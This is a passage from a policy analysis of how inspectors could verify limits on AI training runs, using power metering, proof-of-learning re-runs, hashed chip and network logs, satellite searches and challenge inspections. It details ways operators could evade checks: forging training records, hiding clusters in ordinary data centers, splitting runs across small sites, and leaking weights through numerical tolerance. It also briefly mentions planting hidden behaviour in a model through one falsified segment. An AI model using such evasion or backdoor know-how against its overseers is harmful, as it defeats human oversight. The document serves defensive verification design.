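The reference rule depends on the size of a run, which cannot be determined from a pulse. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden computing a chip's total energy use can rule out. Every operation uses energy, so a limit on energy should also limit the number of operations.

But the price of an operation varies widely. On Nvidia's A100 chip, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format and on the values the chip was multiplying. Suppose inspectors know the operator's declared work and its number format. The most hidden work that the energy total could conceal, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format, is:

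hidden share = (u × (c_high − c_low) + ΔP ÷ F) ÷ c_hidden

Here u is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and c_high and c_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can use. ΔP is the uncertainty in the power the chip draws for anything other than computing, F is the chip's capacity in operations per second, and c_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use.

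An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If declared work uses 42% of that capacity, it performs about 131 trillion a second. At 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, this work could draw between 144 and 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. Uncertainty about other power use adds 41 watts, so inspectors cannot account for about 184 watts. If each hidden operation uses 0.51 picojoules, that is enough power for hidden work at 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The hidden work can exceed that capacity because it may use a number format in which the chip runs faster. It must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The power and time limits allow the same amount of hidden work when declared work uses 42% of capacity, which makes this the worst case.

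The calculation assumes that every uncertainty favours a cheating operator at once, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that an operator could achieve this. In a trial, they matched the energy use of an honest run while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for the A100 they measured therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of its capacity. Reducing the uncertainty would lower the upper figure.

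| What inspectors know, each row adding to the one above | Hidden work they cannot rule out, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on their own chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two samples of realistic AI computing | 0.071 |
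| That the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Inspectors have no deployable way to determine the operator's clock speed, and without it the figure stays at about 1 even if they repeat the declared work. The next row is an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute, and no meter can check that assumption.

At the imagined site, even the lowest figure, 0.059, is too high to rule out a slow undeclared run. If it held for all 100,000 chips, the unexplained computing would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a threshold-size run, after about 196 days. The 0.41 from the trial would allow about 13 such runs in a year. Over a month, the 0.059 bound would cap hidden work at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors could use it to check for a fast run if every condition in the table held.

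### From one chip to a shared data center

The largest real machine in these tests had eight chips, and the imagined site has 12,500 such machines. Scale helps the inspector in one way, because the power draw of thousands of chips on one training run rises and falls together, while the fluctuations from unrelated jobs partly cancel out. But more chips also mean more false alarms. If each of the 100,000 chips had its own probe, and each probe raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's monitor did, the inspectorate would receive about 11,000 an hour.

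Permitted training is a more basic obstacle. The operator trains its own models at the site and may not have to declare runs below the threshold, while customers adapt models of their own. Several pulses may therefore be present at once, all of them legal. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker would also detect permitted runs, and that matching a pulse to a particular run and measuring the run's size would require energy accounting, which bounds computation only weakly. Recordings of the network traffic between chips might help. A simpler solution would be to require the operator to confine all training to one hall and have inspectors meter the others separately. Any strong, lasting pulse in those other halls would then need an explanation.

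A power signal that looks like training could have an innocent cause. Kimpson and colleagues tested their more elaborate detectors on five simulated loads that trained no model, including a scientific program with a training-like cycle, a chip's own power-management loop and inference fed in regular bursts. The detectors labelled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. An inspectorate could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but an operator who learned what was on the list could try to disguise training as one of them.

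Inspectors would also need to place the meter between the chips and any equipment that smooths the data center's swings in demand. Data centers may install such equipment for the sake of the grid, and a meter on the grid side of it would record little of the pulse. In a large building, inspectors might need dozens of meters, each protected against tampering.

Ko and Zhu could compare their model of training power only loosely with real measurements, because data-center companies keep theirs private. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record a real training run on many chips with an outside meter but do not yet have the equipment. Their recording would still not include customers' workloads. For a fair trial, a cloud company would have to let researchers meter a working data hall for some months. The company would also have to start training runs without telling the researchers when, so that they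 could count missed runs and false alarms.

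## Checking a declared training run from its records

An inspector with only a power meter may notice a large training run, but cannot tell how large it is or whether it is the run the operator declared. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their energy calculation that the declared work ran, and leave proving it to other methods. The most direct method is to use the operator's records of the run to repeat some of the computing.

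### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips should keep evidence of their own work. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a slice of the weights, which changes at every step. The chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip at random times and store a fingerprint of the slice where the operator cannot alter it. The times have to be random because an operator who knew them could load other weights just beforehand.

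The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file with the same string. An inspector can therefore hold the hash of a secret file without learning the secret, and later use it to check whether the file the operator produces is the original.

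The operator keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings and random seed, the training data in the order they were used, and copies of the unfinished model saved along the way. An inspector picks a chip at random, reads its hashes of model weights and asks for the transcript that accounts for each one. If training as the transcript describes would have produced those weights, the inspector can read the size of the run from the transcript. An operator that has no transcript for a hash has to explain why.

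Inspectors would need to check only a few chips. One of Shavit's estimates assumes an owner with 100,000 H100 chips, each storing one hash every ten days on average, and a threshold of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who examined about 60 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. This applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because an operator confronted with a hash from earlier in the run could hand over an honest transcript up to that point and claim that training stopped there. To catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would therefore have to set the threshold at half that amount.

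Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Under those assumptions, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip checks a year, which would take 232 inspectors making 1,000 checks each. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The proposal depends on chips that can protect their own logs. Shavit conceded that someone with unlimited physical access could defeat this protection, so inspectors would also check each sampled chip for damage. He also found no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it is running AI training or a climate simulation. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the operator lets inspectors monitor.

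Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges for methods built into the chip, and warned that insecure chips might need replacing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a separate tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each chip and save snapshots of the chip's memory, which might avoid the need to replace chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

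### Committing to the records

Researchers have made more progress on checking whether a transcript is true. Hengrui Jia and colleagues published the basic method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The operator saves the model at regular intervals during training, and the inspector re-runs a few of the segments between saves and compares the results with the saved copies.

The operator has to commit to the records before it knows which segments the inspector will choose. It can do this by filing one hash for the whole run. It hashes each saved copy, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one 32-byte string remains. Changing any saved copy would change that string. For a run with 10,000 saved copies, the operator can prove that a particular copy belongs to the set by supplying 14 intermediate hashes, less than half a kilobyte.

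Suppose the operator of the imagined site declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 77,000 chips 30 days, and divides it into 10,000 segments. Each segment lasts a little over four minutes and takes 10²² FLOP. With one 12-terabyte copy per segment, the operator has to store 120,000 terabytes until the inspectors have made their choice.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking scientific results, reduces the storage by filing hashes in instalments. After each instalment, a random draw picks the segments to check, and the operator deletes the rest. This needed 5 to 17 times less storage in their measurements. But they point out that if the operator knows there will be 100 draws and has seen all of them, it can invent the rest of the run without risk. They suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, with a fixed probability, so that the operator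 can't learn anything about later draws from earlier ones.

### Re-running a sample

Once the draw is over, the operator delivers the saved copy at the start of each chosen segment, the training data for that segment and the saved copy at the end. A facility that both sides trust checks these files against the filed hash, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the operator's. The sampling works as it does for the chip list. If a share s of the segments is false and the inspectors re-run k of them, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

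P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 3% of the 10,000 segments are false, re-running 100 finds at least one with a probability of about 95%:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Re-running the 100 segments takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the run's compute. A facility with 1,000 chips working at half speed would need about 23 days. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires about 2,600 re-runs, or a quarter of the whole run.

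For the reference rule, the cases that matter most are those in which a larger share of the declared work is false. An operator might declare a run that never took place to account for chip-hours spent on a hidden one, but re-running any segment of the invented run would expose it. Padding many genuine jobs a little would be harder to detect. Even so, padding that covers a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would make up about 8% of the site's declared total for the year. Re-running fewer than 40 segments, drawn from all the declared work in proportion to FLOP, would reveal it with 95% probability. Most of that work is inference for customers, so the operator would have to keep records of that too.

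Small changes are harder to detect. With 100 re-runs out of 10,000 segments, an operator who falsifies one segment has a 99% chance of going undetected. Falsifying one segment hardly affects the size of the run, but it could be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling on three kinds of small neural network. Their forger trained for only part of the run, then repeatedly filed its last genuine copy. When 30% of the run was invented, re-running ten segments missed 2 to 4% of the forgeries. When 10% was invented, it missed 31 to 49%, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. Nearly all the misses occurred because the draw happened to include no invented segments. The team tested only this type of forgery, and their largest network had 500,000 weights, compared with the trillion assumed for the imagined site.

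They also tested whether inspectors could skip the re-running and look only at the statistics the operator logs at each step. The forger filled the gap in its log with genuine statistics from earlier in the run, plus a little noise. Three automatic detectors rated a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reading the operator's log alone therefore does not protect an inspector against this kind of forgery.

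### Why honest machines disagree

Re-running an honestly reported segment of training may not exactly reproduce the operator's result. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip divides a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chip models combine the parts in different orders. The next training step starts from slightly different weights, and the difference grows as training continues.

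Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip with identical software, seeds and settings, and the weights still differed. An inspector can't compare such results by hash, because the slightest difference in the weights changes the hash completely. The inspector has to compare the weights themselves and allow some tolerance.

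Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a segment as:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the end weights the operator filed, and ŵ is the end weights from the re-run. The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. An exact match gives 0, and a forger who files the starting weights as the end weights gets 1. The inspector sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error found when re-running segments of an honest run.

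For a network that classifies pictures, tolerances set this way ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. The method still rejected about 3% of honest runs of that network. It also accepted a forged run with 15 invented steps in a chosen 50-step segment, because the error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. A careful forger could exploit a tolerance that loose, and Srivastava and colleagues note that others have forged records that passed the original proof-of-learning check.

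A tolerance as strict as 1% can lead an inspector to accuse an honest operator. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes rebuilding a published training run of a language model with 150 million weights. The rebuilt run used exactly the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, but its results differed from the original's by more than the 1% limit set in advance. A second rebuild with the same seed, code and settings differed from the first by a similar amount.

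### Making the match exact

The alternative is to remove the differences. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute with extra digits, round the results and log which way it rounded in doubtful cases. An auditor with another type of chip could then copy those choices and get identical weights. This worked for models of up to 117 million weights and made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower.

With exact results, the two sides can also settle a dispute quickly. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the difference arose, and so on. Fourteen comparisons can find the first disputed segment among 10,000, and a judge then has to re-run only that segment.

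Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) took exactness further in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100 chips and published a hash for every step. Their software fixes the order of sums, the rounding method and the sequence of random numbers on all hardware. Someone with a single ordinary computer can replay a step by doing the work of each of the 48 chips in turn and combining the results in the order the cluster used, and the answer should match to the last digit.

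The run used about five times as much computing as it would have with standard optimised software. At that rate, the imagined operator's 30-day run would take 150 days on the same chips. The OPEN-1B run was also small, at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimate, or roughly 1/25,000 of the threshold. Gensyn's library of operations is proprietary, so rival governments would want to examine it before relying on it.

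Making a training run exactly repeatable slows it much less when the inspector uses the same type of chip as the operator. *DASH* (2026), which describes a faster way of scheduling the calculations, reports that the standard repeatable mode can reduce training speed by up to 37.9%, and that companies increasingly adopt repeatable training anyway. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training system of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is repeatable from end to end. An inspectorate could therefore ask large developers for an exact match without making them train five times more slowly, but it would need a stock of every type of chip that the operators use.

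### What a matching transcript leaves open

When the sampled segments match, inspectors have good evidence that the declared run happened as described. They can then calculate its FLOP from the settings and the data, which they cannot do from the chip count or the power meter. The match does not show what other jobs ran on the same chips.

An operator could train up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, hand over an accurate transcript and then secretly continue from the last saved copy of the model. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the one before it ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. But developers often build on an earlier model, and an inspector would then also need that model's transcript to add up the FLOP.

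Re-running a job also confirms its result but not how long it originally took. The operator could support an understated utilization figure by giving inspectors a slow version of its software that produces the same numbers. Inspectors would therefore still have to assume a utilization figure of their own.

Shavit considered forgery harder to rule out here than in ordinary proof-of-learning, because a cheating operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing to forge a false one than the run took. He left this problem unsolved, but suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, because an operator that has to commit to its records first cannot prepare for a test it does not know about.

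He also suggested that operators commit to their training data before the run starts. This is difficult for reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of the data does not exist beforehand. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has helped make such training fully reproducible. If inspectors can regenerate the model's attempts from its weights and a seed, the operator could commit to only the tasks and the seed. That would not work for a model that practises on live websites, which may have changed by the time of the re-run.

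### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes getting the missing evidence about other jobs from the traffic entering and leaving the data center. A device on every cable to the outside world would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectorate, while the operator kept the traffic itself. The inspectorate would later pick a hash, and the operator would have to give the matching data to a trusted facility, which would repeat the computation that produced it. If an answer came from an undeclared model, it would not match a re-run of the declared one.

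The operator could try to hide a message in the freely chosen numbers in the header of each data packet, or in the timing of the packets. The device therefore overwrites those numbers with random ones and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, both sides commit to a number and then reveal it, and the device combines the two into a result that neither side could have predicted.

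Cankaya and colleagues think it is very hard to build a processor that two rival governments would both trust, so their design does not use one. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre that sends part of the light down a second path, gives each side a copy of what the other's equipment transmits. The operator can check that only correct hashes go to the inspectorate, and the inspectorate can check that nobody has altered them on the way.

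Their storage estimate happens to fit the imagined site. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the H100's generation might produce 200 million tokens a second. In the least efficient case, a year's traffic would fill 1.26 million terabytes, on drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. At the same price per drive, storing the saved copies from the declared 30-day run would cost about €2 million.

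Hashing does not automatically keep short messages secret. If each hash covered only one token, the inspectorate could hash all 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing many packets at once.

The main way data could leak out is through the model's answers. A check that re-runs them has to allow for small numerical differences, and an operator could use that allowance to smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token. At the imagined site's maximum output, this comes to 20 megabits a second, enough to send out a two-terabyte weights file in about nine days. Re-running the answers with exactly matching results would close most of this leak. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three types of Nvidia chip for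 one major part of the calculation.

Cankaya and colleagues say their device would not stop a hidden training run. It would make the finished model hard to remove from the data center, provided that nobody carried it out on a drive or sent it by hidden radio. Under the reference rule, the run would still be a violation that the device had not detected. Finding it would depend on checking the declared work and seeing whether that work left enough chips free for a hidden run.

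### The six layers and what exists of them

Baker and colleagues group ways of checking AI agreements into six layers. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and that several together would cover each other's weak points.

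Shavit's chip logs belong to the layer of security features. The traffic device is a network tap, although Baker and colleagues mainly discuss taps on the links between chips, which might detect a hidden run in progress. They group re-running with the sensors because re-running shows what the declared work was and the meters show whether that work accounts for all the computing.

| Component | Furthest demonstration | What an inspectorate would still need |
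|---|---|---|
| Weight hashes logged by the chip | A design, from Shavit | Chips that protect their logs from their owner |
| Records committed by hash | Every step of a run with 1.6 billion weights, by Donaghy and colleagues | A trial on a run thousands of times larger |
| Random re-running within a tolerance | Networks of up to 500,000 weights, by Nguyen and colleagues | Tests against forgers who adapt, and a trusted place to re-run |
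| Exact re-running on other types of chip | The same 1.6-billion-weight run, at five times the cost | A much lower cost |
| Exact re-running on the same type of chip | DeepSeek-V4's training system | An outside inspector's re-run of a large developer's segment |
| Hashing of all traffic | A design and a slow software simulation, by Cankaya and colleagues | A working device and attempts by specialists to defeat it |

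Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the equipment-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Companies could start preparing these records before any agreement exists. Shavit suggested in 2023 that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large runs. If two governments later agreed on inspections, inspectors could check runs that finished before the agreement, as long as the companies had kept the files.

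## Finding data centers that were never declared

Inspectors can count chips, meter power or re-run a declared job only if they already know where the data center is. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA two rights that apply to places no state has declared.

### Access to places off the list

Article 5(c) of the model Protocol covers "[a]ny location specified by the Agency" (quoted in Kerr and Nikitin). The IAEA needs an unresolved question about the state's declaration, but the location does not have to be nuclear. Inspectors may at first only take environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, inspectors may also look around and use radiation detectors. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay at adjacent locations or by other means. Using adjacent locations makes sense for uranium because its particles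 drift beyond the site.

Article 9 extends sampling to a whole region. Inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points and judge whether an undeclared nuclear facility was operating somewhere in the region. The IAEA may not ask for this until its board has approved the technique and procedures and the agency has consulted the state.

Article 5(c) lets inspectors take environmental samples at locations the IAEA specifies, but computing leaves no telltale residue to sample, so an AI agreement would have to let inspectors look around a suspected data center. The article's rule on adjacent locations, which applies when a government can't provide access, carries over better. Inspectors could point a thermal camera at the building from outside the fence or read a meter at the substation that feeds it. A government that refused entry to a military computing center might accept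 that, and inspectors would learn whether the building uses 12 megawatts, but not what it uses the power for.

The agreement would also have to make possessing undeclared hardware a violation. The reference rule covers training runs, so an operator caught with undeclared chips could stop the run and claim, for example, that it rents the chips to film studios.

### Where a lead comes from

Inspectors cannot use either right until they have a location to name, and the IAEA has often depended on other governments to provide one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the satellite images and documents that states gave the agency about Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the intelligence that led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. The paper contains a full draft treaty, written at MIRI,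 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require every country to move all clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared and monitored buildings within 120 days.

Large data centers are easy to spot from above. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish them from warehouses and factories, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group compiles its public database of sites. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show land being cleared for them. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found new buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

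The fans also indicate how much power a site can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of about 210 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Thermal images from drones help show whether a finished building is running.

Paperwork gives more leads. Diesel generators need air quality permits in the United States, and grid operators announce large new connections. A government can go further than researchers by ordering chip distributors to hand over sales records, as Scher and colleagues suggest, or by questioning the technicians who build data centers. At $30,000 each, 8,000 chips cost $240 million, and a payment of that size usually leaves records at both the bank and the seller.

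People can also lead inspectors to undeclared data centers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for an intelligence service to notice when a group of them changes jobs and stops publishing. Their draft offers asylum to anyone who reports a hidden data center and voids any contract that forbids such reports. They note that the IAEA's rules don't protect informants from their governments.

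### How large a hidden site has to be

The operator can make a hidden site smaller by training for longer. The table uses the imagined site's figures of 1.5 kilowatts per chip and half of full speed. The last row instead uses an average of 40% of full speed, to allow for faults and idle time. The floor area assumes 32 chips per rack and three square metres per rack, including aisles but not cooling and power equipment.

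| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips | Power | Floor area of the halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77,000 | 116 megawatts | 7,200 m² |
| 90 days | 26,000 | 39 megawatts | 2,400 m² |
| 231 days | 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 940 m² |
| One year | 8,000 | 12 megawatts | 750 m² |

An operator willing to train for longer can therefore fit a threshold-size run into a hall smaller than many supermarkets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues reach a similar figure, judging data centers with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

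The year-long run is just above the satellite limit on H100 chips, but newer chips need less power for the same work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted in early 2026 required over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. At that rate, the year-long run would need under 6 megawatts, although the total may leave out some of the power used for cooling.

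Better training methods further reduce the size of the clusters that inspectors would need to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up, the smallest cluster that mattered would go from 8,000 chips to about 2,700 after one year and 900 after two, and its power would drop from 12 megawatts to 1.3 over the two years. Koopmanschap and Barten compare monitoring known sites, keeping new chips from leaving the system, and finding hidden sites. They conclude that the search for hidden sites fails first as thresholds drop, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and inspectors would have far more of those to rule out.

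### What independent trackers have found

When Epoch AI launched its data center database in late 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A later estimate of the share is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, so outsiders can do some of this work in China.

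These percentages are a poor guide to how well a search for hidden sites would go. Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024, which lowers the percentages. But companies that announce their buildings and apply for permits are easier to find than companies that are hiding, which raises them. Epoch AI expects to miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, and a hidden cluster would need about an eighth of that to complete a threshold run in a year.

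Tracing chips to their owners has gone further than finding buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, these 4.5 million could make up more than 500 clusters of 8,000 chips.

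To rule out one such cluster using records alone, an inspectorate would have to account for all but 8,000 of the 20.2 million chips, or 99.96%. It would also have to know the total to the same precision. Epoch AI's sales figures rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, and an error of 1% would be about 200,000 chips. Accountants at a large reprocessing plant have the same difficulty, because a quantity worth stealing is smaller than the error in the total. Manufacturers' own records, with serial numbers, would greatly reduce the error, at least until the first resale.

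### A cluster inside an ordinary data center

The operator may not need a secret building, because it could hide AI chips in a large cloud data center full of ordinary processors. 8,000 AI chips would use 12 megawatts, which is 12% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power from its cooling equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an extra 12 megawatts would fall within the margin of error. The standard Amazon data center is even harder to measure because it has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

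Satellite images and power bills would not reveal AI chips hidden in an ordinary data center. Inspectors could still look for evidence that the chips were delivered, interview the staff who installed them, and examine the racks. Scher and colleagues would ask countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors would have reason to question any room that mixed them. They add that this may not be worth the inconvenience, since companies often put the two together.

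### One run spread over many buildings

An operator could also divide the chips among small sites and train one model over the links between them. How small the sites can be depends on memory as well as speed. The unfinished trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 12 terabytes with the extra numbers that training needs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 150 of them to hold one copy:

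12,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 150 chips

If every site keeps its own copy of the model, the 8,000 chips for a year-long run could be spread across 53 buildings. Each would draw 225 kilowatts, about as much as two or three fast chargers for electric cars, and no satellite would pick that out. If the slow links between sites wasted half the computing, the operator would need 107 buildings.

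For this reason, the draft treaty requires countries to declare any cluster of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. At 12 bytes per weight, a model trained within that limit can have at most about 107 billion weights. An operator could train a larger model by storing the numbers less precisely or by dividing the model between sites, though the latter would require much more traffic.

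The sites also have to exchange their results. If each sent one byte per weight every hour, it would transmit a terabyte an hour, or 2.2 gigabits a second, for a year. A business fibre line can carry this, and compression could reduce it. An intelligence service might notice 53 unremarkable addresses constantly sending each other equal amounts of encrypted data, if it were already watching them. The draft also counts chips as one cluster if their connections are faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work together on a job. This traffic is far below that threshold, so to count the sites as one cluster, an inspector would have to prove that they were working together.

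The operator faces an engineering problem, because training across sites connected by slow links gets harder as the model grows. An inspectorate could not rely on that difficulty for long, because researchers have legitimate reasons to overcome it, such as the shortage of single sites with enough electricity.

### Challenge inspections

When evidence suggests that a building is a data center but its government says it is something else, inspectors need to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the strongest procedure for inspecting suspect sites. Any member state may demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No state has ever made such a demand. One likely reason is that the accuser has to make the charge openly and is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

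Scher and colleagues took this clause as their model but changed how it works.

| | Additional Protocol, Article 5(c) | Chemical Weapons Convention | 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The IAEA | Any member state | Any party; the treaty's council can also propose one |
| Who can stop it | The state can offer adjacent locations if it cannot give access | Three-quarters of the 41-member executive council | Either member of the council, at first the United States and China |
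| When inspectors get in | Usually 24 hours after notice | Up to 108 hours after reaching the country | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Traffic leaving the site meanwhile | No special rule | Inspectors can check vehicles other than private cars | Officials can check people and vehicles |

The draft is quicker, which leaves less time to remove hardware. By the earlier estimate, removing 8,000 chips would take more than 80 people in 24 hours, but 19 people could do it in 108 hours. Under the draft, trucks carrying the chips would also have to pass foreign officials at the gate.

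The draft is much weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention on who decides whether a challenge inspection goes ahead. Its council acts by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to the agreement, could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 council members vote against it, and the suspected state may not take part in the decision. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort, with access to everything the treaty's inspectors learn.

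The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a country has 1,000 buildings with a power supply large enough for the 12-megawatt cluster, inspecting 20 at random would have a 2% chance of including the right one. That limit is adequate only if intelligence has already reduced the list to a few dozen.

### How sure an inspectorate could be

Baker and colleagues treat ruling out hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate goal of verification. For hidden sites, their main methods are largely whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, though they call the effectiveness of all three unclear. They consider satellite images and open sources less robust and class them as supplements.

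An undeclared data center is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the site within a year, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 people and over 99% with 500. A purpose-built campus needs thousands of construction workers, while 8,000 chips in an existing data center might need only a few dozen technicians, whom a government could choose for their loyalty.

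A search that finds nothing should lower the inspectorate's suspicion by an amount that depends on how good the search was. If h is the chance, before the search, that a state has a hidden site, and m is the chance that every method would miss it, the chance that remains afterwards is:

remaining chance = h × m ÷ (h × m + 1 − h)

Suppose the initial suspicion that a hidden data center exists, h, is 20%. For a new 116-megawatt campus, assume that satellites would find it 90% of the time, chip records 60% and informants 40%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it, m, is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4%, and a clean search reduces the suspicion from 20% to 0.6%. Satellites would not find a small cluster inside a cloud data center, and a careful buyer might cut the chance of detection through chip records to 20%. With informants still at 40%, m is 48%, and a clean search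 leaves the suspicion at about 11%.

These inputs are guesses, and nobody has measured the real values. A government could measure them by hiding a cluster of known size on its own territory, under the kind of cover story a cheating state would use, and asking a separate team to find it. Until someone tries this, an inspectorate could reasonably say that no state has an undeclared campus as large as the imagined site, but it could not rule out an undeclared cluster of 8,000 chips.

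Controlling new chip production would help more than a better search. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared building, they would have to look for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. This is feasible because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the memory they need. But chips missed in that first search would keep working for years. If 3% failed each year, the rate assumed earlier for the imagined site, a hidden stock of 8,000 would still have about 7,300 working chips after three years. By then, if training methods kept improving threefold a year, about 300 of them could do the job that once needed all 8,000.

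## Inspecting without exposing secrets

Even an honest operator may want to keep inspectors from seeing parts of a building, to protect its secrets. Nuclear companies had this concern long before the Additional Protocol. In 1967 the United States offered to put its own civil plants under safeguards, to show that inspections would not burden other countries' industries with extra costs or leaked trade secrets. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department's explanation of the American Protocol, the offer was critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

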